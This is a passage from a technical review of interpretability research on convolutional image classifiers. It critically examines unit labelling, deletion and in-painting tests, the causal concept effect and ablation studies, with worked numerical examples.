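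Gale and colleagues also tested pictures made by activation maximisation. They generated 100 pictures for each unit and asked volunteers whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of volunteers said yes for 59% of the units in the output layer, but for only 4% in the last convolutional layer and 3% in fc6. When volunteers agreed on a name for a unit, the name matched the class of the most strongly activating photograph 95% of the time in the output layer, but only 34% of the time in the last convolutional layer. So a unit may not respond selectively to an object even when its pictures clearly show that object.

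### Error margins for labels

One response to false alarms is to report them alongside the label. Dalal and colleagues found that their Wikipedia-based labels varied greatly in quality. The "cross walk" unit responded to 91% of pictures of crossings and 29% of other pictures. The "building" unit responded to 81% of pictures of buildings and 73% of other pictures, a difference that was not statistically significant.

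In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) used web images to measure how often units fire for pictures without the labelled concept. They tested four thresholds, from any response at all to 60% of the unit's maximum. The table shows some of the results. A central reservation is the strip that divides the two sides of a road.

| Label and units | Pictures with the concept: any response | Pictures without it: any response | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
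|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffet (62) | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Central reservation (43) | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Skyscraper (22) | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Skyscraper (22, 54 and 63 together) | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Requiring three skyscraper units to fire together halves the false alarms and loses only about 4% of the skyscrapers. This agrees with Fong and Vedaldi's finding that combinations of units usually represent a concept better than single units do. Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, but Dalal and colleagues give hit rates only for the lowest threshold, so it is unknown how many more skyscrapers a higher threshold misses.

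They interpret the margins too generously. According to them, if the buffet unit exceeds 20% of its maximum, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But 12.4% is how often the unit fires for pictures without a buffet, not how often its detections are wrong. If one picture in 100 showed a buffet and the unit fired for every one of those, it would also fire for about 12 of the other 99, so about 92% of its detections would be wrong.

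Dalal and colleagues then tested whether the margins hold for 1,050 ADE20K pictures, after paying online workers to add missing annotations. False alarms were significantly rarer than in the web images for 72 of 132 combinations of label and threshold, but more common for some others. The buffet unit exceeded 20% of its maximum for 25.8% of the ADE20K pictures without a buffet, twice the stated margin. A second test also found fewer false alarms overall, but it included only the combinations that had passed the first test, which is the circular analysis that Makin and Orban de Xivry warn about.

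### Labels made of several concepts

The bus units might fit their labels poorly because no single word describes what they respond to. Mu and Andreas therefore looked for logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using 1,105 annotated concepts from ADE20K. As in the original Network Dissection, a unit's active region was the area where its response was in the top 0.5%.

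Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels. Water covers 300 pixels, 60 of them active, so the label "water" has an IoU of 60/340 = 0.18. Rivers cover another 100 pixels, 30 of them active, so "water OR river" has an IoU of 90/410 = 0.22. If 250 of the 400 water and river pixels are blue, and 10 of those are active, adding "AND NOT blue" leaves 150 pixels, 80 of them active, and raises the IoU to 80/170 = 0.47.

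With 1,105 concepts and three ways to attach each one (OR, AND, AND NOT), there are nearly 4 million formulas with two concepts and about 12 billion with three. Mu and Andreas use beam search, which keeps only a few promising candidates at each step:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten with the highest IoU.
2. Extend each of these ten with every concept, in all three ways. This gives about 33,000 new formulas.
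3. Keep the ten best formulas.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the formulas reach the maximum length, then return the best one.

The mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas improved it little. Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula for the same unit, which included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, had an IoU of 0.17. Fifteen units had shared the single-concept label "pool table", which hid differences between them.

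Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units by hand and judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. For 50 of these, the formula combined related words, such as several kinds of tower. For another 28, the words were unrelated but the image regions looked alike. For example, the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a unit that responded to vertical rails, a pattern missing from the list of concepts. The other 10 responded to a narrower version of a concept, such as water that is not blue.

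The remaining 40 units (31%) were polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated concepts. One responded to bookcases and fire stations, and another to gyms and windmills. Such units make it hard to explain a decision. If the bookcase unit raises the score for "library", we cannot tell from its activity in a picture whether the network responded to bookcases or to something that looks like a fire station.

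La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that the rise in IoU with longer formulas can also be artificial. A search over longer formulas has more candidates to choose from, so the best score can hardly fall. In their tests on ResNet-18, formulas of three concepts raised the mean IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, but most other measures of quality barely improved. The share of a unit's active region inside the labelled concept went from 0.14 to 0.15. Among pictures containing the labelled concept, the share where the unit's active region overlapped it fell from 0.58 to 0.53.

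La Rosa and colleagues also objected to using only the strongest 0.5% of responses, since the next layer receives the weaker ones too. They divided each unit's responses into five ranges, from weak to strong, and found a formula for each. The weakest range almost always received labels such as "black OR blue OR grey", which the algorithm also produced for untrained networks. The stronger ranges often had more specific labels. The researchers inspected 128 units across all five ranges and judged about 85% to be polysemantic, although they call this count subjective. Unit 368, for example, responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. The figure of 31% therefore describes only the strongest responses, and a label fitted to them can miss much of what a unit passes on.

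### Checking the scores and the labels

The audits described so far use different scores, and a label can do well on one and badly on another. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scores by checking whether they penalise labels that are obviously too broad or too narrow. Its example is a unit that responds to pets. Given pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit fires for the dogs and the cat.

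| Label | Precision | Hit rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", because every picture that makes the unit fire shows an animal. The hit rate cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog", because the unit fires for every dog. Only IoU singles out "pet". (The table uses this section's definitions. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names precision and recall, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

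The researchers turned this example into two tests. One randomly deletes half of the pictures that count as showing the concept, and the other adds random pictures until there are twice as many. A sound score should fall in both tests. Five scores fell in both for more than 90% of units: IoU, Pearson's correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which averages precision and hit rate) and AUPRC (which summarises the two over all thresholds). Precision over the most strongly activating pictures, a very common way to check labels, never fell when the researchers added false examples.

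Informedness can also overrate a label that is too narrow when the concept is rare. Suppose a unit fires for exactly the 1,000 monarchs in a million pictures, but its label covers only 500 of them. The hit rate is still 1 and the false-alarm rate is only 0.05%, so informedness is 0.9995, while IoU drops to 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same bias towards narrow labels in a rescaled version of informedness. The best informedness scores from 2020 may therefore overstate how well the units fit their classes, which strengthens the conclusion that the units are poor detectors.

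IoU, the score that Mu and Andreas maximised, passes both tests. However, the tests do not cover the gain from longer formulas, and Oikarinen and colleagues describe them as necessary but not sufficient. They apply the framework to the link between the picture and the unit, so a unit whose label has a perfect score may still have no effect on the output.

Another way to check a label is to make new pictures of the concept and see whether the unit responds. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SIEVE. It keeps units whose strongest responses are far above their typical response, groups the pictures that produced those strong responses, and uses CLIP to suggest labels for each group. An image generator then makes pictures from each label. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that produce a response strong enough to be in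 the top 1% of the unit's responses to ordinary photographs.

For one unit, the label "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 98%, while "small round beards", suggested by the pictures that activated the unit most strongly, had a rate of only 26%. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18, SIEVE's labels had a mean rate of about 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier labelling method, and 45% for Network Dissection. Part of this lead arises because SIEVE discards labels with below-average rates before averaging. Without this step, its mean was about 73%.

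The activation rate is a kind of hit rate, so it shares the weakness in the pets example. A unit that responds to all curly hair would also have a high activation rate with the label "poodle". Oikarinen and colleagues warn that checks based on generated pictures favour labels that are too narrow, and they advise against relying on these checks alone.

Ji and colleagues also argue that some units are redundant or don't help the network tell classes apart, so labelling them would mislead people about its decisions. They infer this from earlier research on redundancy and from units whose strongest responses have no consistent pattern. But a unit with scattered responses can still have a large weight in the next layer, so only changing its activity would show whether it matters to the network's decisions. They report one such test, on a ResNet-50 unit that responds mainly to cats' eyes. Switching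 it off reduced accuracy mostly for cats and related animals, so this unit's label matched its effect.

### Whether pictures of a unit help people predict its response

Some researchers have argued that the synthetic pictures made by activation maximisation show what causes a unit to respond, while photographs show only what tends to occur with its response. A photograph of a dog's face, for example, cannot show whether the unit responds to the face or the eye. If the synthetic pictures do show causes, people who see them should be able to predict how changing a photograph will affect the unit. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this on InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet.

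The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels. In one copy they put the square where it lowered the unit's response most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants chose the copy that they thought activated the unit more. Four groups first saw nine reference pictures for the unit, which were synthetic pictures, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch. A fifth group saw no reference pictures. Each group had 50 online participants, and two of the researchers also did the task.

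Guessing would give 50%. Participants were right in 67% of trials with synthetic reference pictures, 66% to 67% with other kinds, and 60% with none. Always choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object reached 63%. The two researchers did only slightly better than the other participants, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the low scores.

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that synthetic pictures give people no better causal understanding of units than ordinary photographs do. A unit that responded to a yellow and black pattern was easy to predict, but for most others people's predictions were close to chance or just above it. The squares used to cover parts of the pictures had a fixed size and shape, so they often hid more or less than the relevant part, and other ways of changing the pictures might give different results.

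### Fit and accuracy

Mu and Andreas compared the fit of each unit's label with the network's accuracy on the inputs that activated the unit. Across units, this accuracy correlated with the IoU of the unit's formula at r = 0.31, so differences in IoU account for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. The correlation became stronger as the formulas grew longer.

This is much stronger evidence of an association than the 2017 study's, because it rests on hundreds of units rather than sixteen scenes. It still shows only an association, because nobody changed the units to see whether accuracy would change. Units with a high IoU may simply respond to objects found in scenes that are easy to classify.

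The same analysis gave the opposite result for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The better a short formula described a unit, the less accurate the model was when that unit was active (r = −0.60). Many of the formulas described crude shortcuts. For example, one unit responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and pushed the model towards "contradiction". A unit can therefore fit its description well without contributing to correct answers, and the vision result depends on the list of concepts, which people chose as relevant to scenes.

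### Editing pictures to match a label

Mu and Andreas's last experiment tests whether the formulas can predict errors. They studied the layer just before the class scores, where each unit has one weight for each class. A large positive weight means the unit's activity raises the score of that class. They looked for units with a large weight for some class and a formula that seemed irrelevant to that class, then edited a picture by hand to change the unit's activity.

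Most of the units that contributed to "swimming hole" had sensible labels, such as water and foliage, but one responded to water that is not blue. When Mu and Andreas turned the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, ResNet-18 classified it as a grotto. Several other networks trained on Places365 did the same. Another unit contributed to "clean room", a sterile laboratory or factory room, and also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed ResNet-18's classification from "corridor" to "clean room", but the other networks did not make this mistake.

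AlexNet and the other networks do not contain ResNet-18's water unit, so their errors must come from something they share, most likely a pattern in the training photographs. Mu and Andreas reach the same conclusion. The igloo error appears to be specific to one network. It is better evidence for the formula than the water error is, because without the formula there would have been little reason to try an igloo.

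They also varied the size and position of the pasted objects. If the object was too small, the network's answer usually didn't change. Otherwise the igloo produced the intended answer quite reliably, while a cradle pasted into a street to produce "fire escape" worked less often.

Among this section's experiments that measure the network's answer, these are the first to change a picture deliberately, so they show that adding an igloo or recolouring water can change a decision. They do not show how often a formula predicts such a change, because the researchers chose promising examples and give no success rate. They also do not isolate the effect of the labelled unit, because a pasted igloo alters the activity of many units at once. Mu and Andreas caution against relying on their explanations as "causal proof that a model is encoding a concept". They add that the lack of a good formula does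 not prove that the concept is absent, and that explanations of single units cannot by themselves establish a causal chain from the picture to the decision.

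## Deleting objects from the picture

Mu and Andreas edited a few hand-picked pictures. A more systematic test is to delete objects from many pictures and record which deletions change the network's answer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), which is also the source of the 75% precision rule for object detectors.

### What remains of a bedroom

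The network, Places-CNN, has AlexNet's design and learned 205 kinds of scene from 2.4 million photographs. It names the right scene for half of new photographs. Zhou and colleagues reduced each picture to the least that the network needed:

1. Take a picture that the network classifies correctly and divide it into segments.
2. Remove the segment whose removal lowers the score of the correct class least.
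3. Repeat step 2 until the network gives a wrong answer.
4. Keep what was left just before the error. This is the minimal image.

They removed each segment by editing the differences between neighbouring pixels, because painting over the area would leave a hard-edged hole. At first, a program drew the segments, and beds often seemed to remain in pictures of bedrooms, and paintings in pictures of art galleries. They then repeated this with pictures from the SUN database, in which people had outlined and named every object, so that they could count the objects that remained.

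| Scene | Objects left in the minimal images |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

This is better evidence about decisions than the 2017 correlations, because the researchers changed the picture and used the network's score to choose what to remove next. They also compared versions of the same photograph, so differences in lighting or camera angle between photographs cannot explain the result.

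Zhou and colleagues did not control for an object's size, for example by comparing the bed with an equal area of something else. Removing a large object alters more pixels, which may lower the score whatever the object is. Size cannot be the whole explanation, though, since walls often cover more of a bedroom than the bed does but remained after the deletions far less often.

The 21% may also depend on how many of the bedrooms have a window. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether it is a share of all bedrooms or only of those with a window. If it is a share of all bedrooms and half of them have a window, the window survived in 42% of the pictures that had one.

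The order of removal also affects which objects survive. Suppose either the bookcase or a pile of books is enough for the answer "bookstore". The procedure removes whichever lowers the score less, say the books, and then cannot remove the bookcase without causing an error. Only the bookcase counts as a survivor, although the books would also have been enough. This is the overdetermination that Mueller describes, applied to objects instead of units. Finally, a picture that has lost most of its segments is unlike anything in the training set, so the last error may come partly from the editing.

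Zhou and colleagues also counted how many units in the last convolutional layer online workers had matched to each kind of object. The counts correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in SUN, and at 0.84 with the number of scene classes for which it is the most informative object. Training therefore seems to produce detectors mainly for objects that help tell scenes apart. This evidence is again correlational, and 115 of the layer's 256 units did not detect objects.

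### Removing objects by in-painting

In-painting fills a hole in a picture with plausible background, usually using a second neural network. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, used it to test how much the recognition of one object depends on the objects around it. They cut out objects along outlines drawn by annotators and filled the gaps with an in-painting network. This network had no access to the classifiers under test, so it could not learn to fool them.

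They removed only objects that cover less than 30% of the picture, because the in-painter has to generate most of the scene when an object is larger. They list beds, sofas and mountains among the categories that are hard to remove. The limit therefore excludes many of the objects that mattered most in the 2014 experiment.

Their classifier decides, for each of 80 kinds of object in the COCO collection of everyday photographs, whether the object is present. A keyboard classifier should give a higher score to a picture with a keyboard and no monitor than to one with a monitor and no keyboard. For each class c, Shetty and colleagues measured how often this fails:

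V_min(c) = share of pictures containing c in which the lowest score after removing one *other* object is below the score after removing c

V_mean(c) is defined the same way but uses the average score instead of the lowest. In one picture, the keyboard classifier gave a score of 4.67 with the keyboard removed and 1.99 with the keyboard present but the monitors removed, which counts as a violation.

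Averaged over all classes, V_min was 34% and V_mean was 24%. The mouse classifier violated the stricter condition in more than 90% of pictures. Yet it had a high average precision of 0.88, which measures how well it ranks pictures with a mouse above pictures without one. A classifier can thus do well on ordinary photographs while depending heavily on a monitor or a desk.

V_min probably overstates the problem somewhat. It takes the worst of several edits, so a picture with many objects has more chances to fail. An in-painter that leaves traces of the keyboard could also keep the keyboard score high. V_mean avoids the first difficulty but not the second.

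Shetty and colleagues tested the same edits on a segmentation network, which labels every pixel. They counted how often removing one object raised or lowered the IoU of another object's region by more than a set threshold. Removing a car affected the road in 21% of pictures and the sidewalk in 22%. Removing a plant affected the pot in 50%, often because the network then labelled the pot a trash can.

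They argue that in-painting artefacts cannot explain these results, because artefacts would disturb every class, whereas most pairs of objects showed no effect. The network also segmented roads and sidewalks less accurately in unedited photographs without cars. Its IoU was 0.86 for roads and 0.67 for sidewalks on 258 test pictures with cars, but 0.68 and 0.40 on 149 pictures without them. The pictures without cars may differ in other ways, but they contain no in-painting.

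Training on edited pictures reduced the dependence. With a penalty for violations, V_min fell from 34% to 25% and V_mean from 24% to 14%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed the same. For the mouse, V_min fell from 95% to 36%. Removing other objects affected a segmentation network trained on edited pictures in 9% of road pictures and 14% of sidewalk pictures. The network also did better on unedited photographs of streets without cars, which makes it more likely that the original dependence was real.

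### Why the filling matters

When researchers delete an object from a picture, they have to fill the gap with something, and the network processes that too. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, compared four ways to fill the gap, using 1,000 photographs of birds. They removed each bird along its outline and measured how often Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, still named the right species.

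| What fills the bird's outline | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The original bird | 92.3% |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| In-painted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

For the same birds and outlines, accuracy varies sixfold depending on what fills the deleted area. Blur is the weakest form of deletion. Even when Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire pictures, the average confidence in the correct class was 0.32. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.001.

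Noise gave the lowest accuracy, but it is not necessarily the best filling. It leaves the bird's shape visible, as do blur and grey, and it may lower accuracy simply by disturbing the network. Only the in-painter removes the shape. The 8.9% of pictures still classified correctly after in-painting may be those whose background suggests the species.

The filling used to replace a deleted region can be very misleading. For one photograph of a freight car, the classifier gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square reduced this to 0.391, while greying out patches of the background, with the car still visible, reduced it to 0.003. Taken literally, these results would mean that the background matters far more than the car.

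Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this distortion in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by blacking out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet pictures and recording a ResNet-50's predictions. With half of each picture covered, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because the pattern of black squares resembled them. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first, and once a quarter of the picture was black, they had little to do with its content.

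Jain and colleagues then ranked the regions of each picture by importance and deleted the top ones. On the ResNet, deleting regions in random order changed the answers about as fast as following a ranking made for that network, so a deletion test in this form cannot distinguish important regions from unimportant ones. After they retrained the network on pictures with half their squares missing, the two orders gave different results again. In a vision transformer, researchers can drop a region's tokens instead of filling the region in, which also avoids most of the bias. Convolutional networks do not allow this because their filters need a complete grid of pixels.

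The choice also affects which explanation method appears best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves this for a model that outputs a weighted sum of pixels. Setting pixel xᵢ to zero removes wᵢxᵢ from the output, so a deletion test favours methods that rank pixels by weight times value. If the test adds random noise instead, it favours methods that rank pixels by weight alone.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show that the problem persists in medical classifiers. A vision transformer that had correctly found a brain tumour classified the scan as healthy after they blacked out other parts of it, with the tumour still visible. They leave the network unchanged and correct its output scores z to Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the corrected output on a masked picture matches the original output on the whole picture. This takes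 little compute and reduces the bias. However, the correction is fitted to reproduce the original output even when the mask has covered real evidence, so it could also hide some genuine effects of deletion.

The filling also complicates the modern successors of minimal images. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, looked for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a classifier's answer when all other pixels take a fixed value. Finding exact minimal sets takes too much computation, so they used an approximate search. Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the sets covered about 5% to 8% of the picture for three ConvNeXt networks (a recent convolutional design), about 14% for ResNet-152 and 23% to 25% for Inception.

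Different networks also relied on different pixels. The overlap between the best models' pixel sets was between 0.14 and 0.30, where 1 means identical. Even a single network can have several disjoint sets for the same picture. In a photograph of a home theatre, two networks had nearly the same minimal pixels, yet one classified it as "home theater" and the other as "television". Knowing which pixels suffice therefore does not settle which concept the network found in them. The sizes of the sets are also hard to interpret. Kelly and colleagues consider two reasons a network may need few pixels, either that it relies on little evidence or that it tolerates blanked-out pictures well.

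When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird and had an in-painter fill in the background, it added feathers and beaks there, so this in-painter is better suited to deleting an object than to isolating one. Large regions are still a problem for newer generators. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint regions to look more like the classifier's second-choice class. It repaints at most half of each picture, because beyond that the generator often adds another object.

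### The causal concept effect

All these tests estimate how the output would change if one concept were different and everything else stayed the same. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave this quantity a definition:

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here, I is a picture, f(I) is the classifier's output, and E is the average over pictures. do(C = 1) means that someone sets the concept C to present, and do(C = 0) means that someone sets it to absent. Without the "do", the formula would compare pictures that happen to contain the concept with pictures that don't, so it would measure an association.

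Suppose a classifier scores pictures for "bicycle" with the rule 0.1 + 0.7 × bicycle + 0.1 × car. Bicycles and cars often appear together on streets, and a set of 100 pictures divides as follows.

| Picture shows | Number | Score as it is | Score with a car | Score without a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle and car | 40 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Bicycle only | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Car only | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
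| Neither | 40 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The 50 pictures with a car have an average score of (40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.2)/50 = 0.76, and the 50 without one have an average of (10 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.1)/50 = 0.24, so the association is 0.52. If an editor puts a car into every picture, the average is 0.55, and if the editor removes every car, it is 0.45, so the causal concept effect is 0.10. Most of the association comes from the bicycles that tend to accompany cars.

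Goyal and colleagues measured the same gap in trained networks. They varied how strongly a concept was correlated with one of two classes in the training pictures, then changed the concept and kept the rest of the picture the same. The concepts were the colour of a horizontal or vertical bar, an object pasted into photographs of bathrooms and showers, and blonde hair in portraits of women and men. They used an image generator for the portraits because they could not change the hair in reality.

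| Concept | Share of pictures with it, in each class | Association | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Blonde hair | 60% and 40% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Blonde hair | 99% and 1% | 0.75 | 0.52 |

The association is larger than the effect in every row. The effect grows with the bias in the training pictures, so the network can learn to use a coincidence in the data, though it does not always do so. When 90% of horizontal bars and only 10% of vertical bars were red, the network still learned to ignore colour.

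Researchers cannot directly switch a concept on or off in an ordinary photograph, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept. For the pasted object in the most biased setting, the estimated effect was 0.65, close to the true 0.69. A variant that regenerates a real picture with the concept switched gave only 0.35. The estimates depend on the generator, which may have learned to add cars whenever it draws bicycles. The definition of the effect also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which is false for concepts that exclude one another.

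### Editing concepts with newer generators

Image generators have improved greatly since 2019, and researchers now use them to edit concepts in pictures. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 to remove 41 concepts from ImageNet pictures, such as stripes from zebras and grass from pictures of golf balls. They tested four convolutional networks on the pictures before and after the edits. They also calculated how important each concept was to the class, using a concept direction, a weighted combination of a layer's units that represents the concept.

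Removing a concept lowered its importance by only 0.031 on average, and most changes were near zero. But where importance fell more, the class probability usually fell more too (rank correlation 0.656). This links the hidden activity to the output more closely than the earlier deletion tests do, though the link is weaker than it looks because the importance score is itself calculated from gradients of the class output. Astolfi and colleagues also treat the correlation as a sign that the edits worked, so it cannot serve as independent evidence that the networks use the concepts. Some edits also remove nearly the whole object, such as those that leave a golf ball no longer spherical.

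Lapedriza and Torralba, who worked on the 2014 study, later helped to build an agent that searches for such dependencies automatically (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*). The agent uses a language model to propose a cue that a vision model may rely on, generates or edits pictures to test the proposal, and revises it when the scores do not fit. To check the agent, the team built 130 models with planted dependencies of 18 types, such as a detector whose score for an object drops unless the setting is a beach. The agent's descriptions improved over successive rounds, usually two to four.

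In tests on existing models, the agent concluded that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians, and that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers. It based these conclusions partly on comparisons between newly generated pictures with and without the cue. These pictures also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is less strict than removing one crosswalk from one photograph.

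*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) instead builds the classifier into the image generator, with a layer of named concepts that a user can switch on and off. The edits then follow the concepts that the classifier uses, but they explain this combined model and give no direct evidence about a separately trained convolutional network.

### From the pixels to the hidden detector

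A clean deletion shows that the output depends on the pixels that changed. If removing the bed changes the output from "bedroom" to "living room", the bed's pixels influenced it, but not necessarily through the unit that Network Dissection would label "bed".

Deleting a bed, like pasting in an igloo, changes the activations of many units at once. If the score depended only on a unit that responds to folded fabric, deleting the bed would still lower the score, because the sheets would be removed too. The activation of a bed unit would also fall, even though that unit had no effect on the score.

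To trace the route through the network, a researcher has to change the hidden activity as well as the picture. *V-SEAM* (2025) describes a way to do both in models that answer questions about images. It edits the region a question concerns, then copies hidden activity between runs to see which parts of the model can restore the original answer. Experiments on convolutional scene classifiers more commonly leave the picture unchanged and switch off units.

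## Switching off units, and training networks that lack selective ones

Researchers ablate a unit by switching it off while leaving the photograph unchanged, so any change in the output must come from that unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, ablated units in image classifiers and found that units that respond mainly to one class matter no more to a network's performance than other units do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that removing a single unit from an image classifier can greatly reduce its accuracy on particular classes. The two findings are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because Morcos and colleagues measured performance over all classes and Zhou and colleagues also measured it class by class.

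### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues studied why some networks do well on new pictures while others only memorise the training pictures. They trained some networks on correct labels and others on partly or fully shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Then they set more and more units to zero, in random order, and found that accuracy fell faster in the networks that had memorised. They also trained 200 networks on the correct labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The five networks that did best on new pictures lost accuracy more slowly as units were set to zero than the five that did worst.

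Networks that generalise well therefore seem to depend less on any small set of units. This made the researchers ask whether the units that interpretability research singles out, those with a clear preference, are important at all. They measured the preference with an index of class selectivity. For each unit, they averaged its response over the feature map and then over all pictures of a class. If μ_max is the average for the unit's favourite class and μ_rest the average over all other classes, then

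selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. A unit with an average response of 4 to bedrooms and 1 to other scenes scores (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6.

Morcos and colleagues then switched off units one at a time and measured how much the network's loss, the error that training minimises, rose on test pictures. In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the rise in loss (rank correlation 0.095). In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units again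 raised the loss no more than removing others.

The index gives a low score to a unit that carries a little information about every class, so the researchers repeated the analysis with mutual information, which does count that information. The results were similar. They also found that batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales a layer's responses, made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. They concluded that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that methods that explain a network through single units, such as activation maximisation, may mislead. But they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, so they noted that the result might not apply to units that respond to a feature such as a wheel or a bed.

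### The classes that a missing unit harms

Zhou, who also led the 2014 deletion experiments, and his colleagues objected to averaging accuracy over all classes. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, they found a unit in the last convolutional layer that responded to beds. Switching it off lowered accuracy over all 365 scene classes from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

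Overall accuracy hardly moves because each scene makes up a small part of the test set, which has 200 pictures per scene and 73,000 in all. A loss of 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms amounts to 76 pictures, about 0.1% of the test set. Small gains on other classes can offset some of that loss.

The bed unit was one of many that mattered to particular classes. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing any single unit in the three convolutional layers tested lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

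These figures cover only the worst-hit of 365 classes for each unit, so even a meaningless change to the layer would produce a drop somewhere. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared removing single units with removing random mixtures of units. They rotated the layer's responses into these mixtures, as in the 2017 dissection study, set one mixture to zero, and rotated back, so any damage comes from the mixture they removed. The worst-hit class lost more accuracy when they removed a unit than when they removed a mixture, so the information that particular classes need is somewhat concentrated in single units. For overall accuracy, the difference between units and mixtures was tiny.

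They also removed units in groups. For each class, a greedy search switched off the unit whose removal hurt accuracy on that class most, then the next, and so on. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made a negligible difference. Zhou and colleagues appear to have chosen the units and measured the damage on the same pictures, which would exaggerate the drops somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a gap this large.

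They then compared the damage from switching off each unit with the unit's properties. Switching off more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, confirming the 2018 result of Morcos and colleagues, but it did more damage to the worst-hit class. A unit's IoU with its best-matching concept, the score from Network Dissection, also predicted the damage to the worst-hit class, but less strongly than class selectivity did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that units that match a concept contribute to many classes. A snow detector, for example, could help the network recognize ski resorts, glaciers and igloos without being decisive for any of them.

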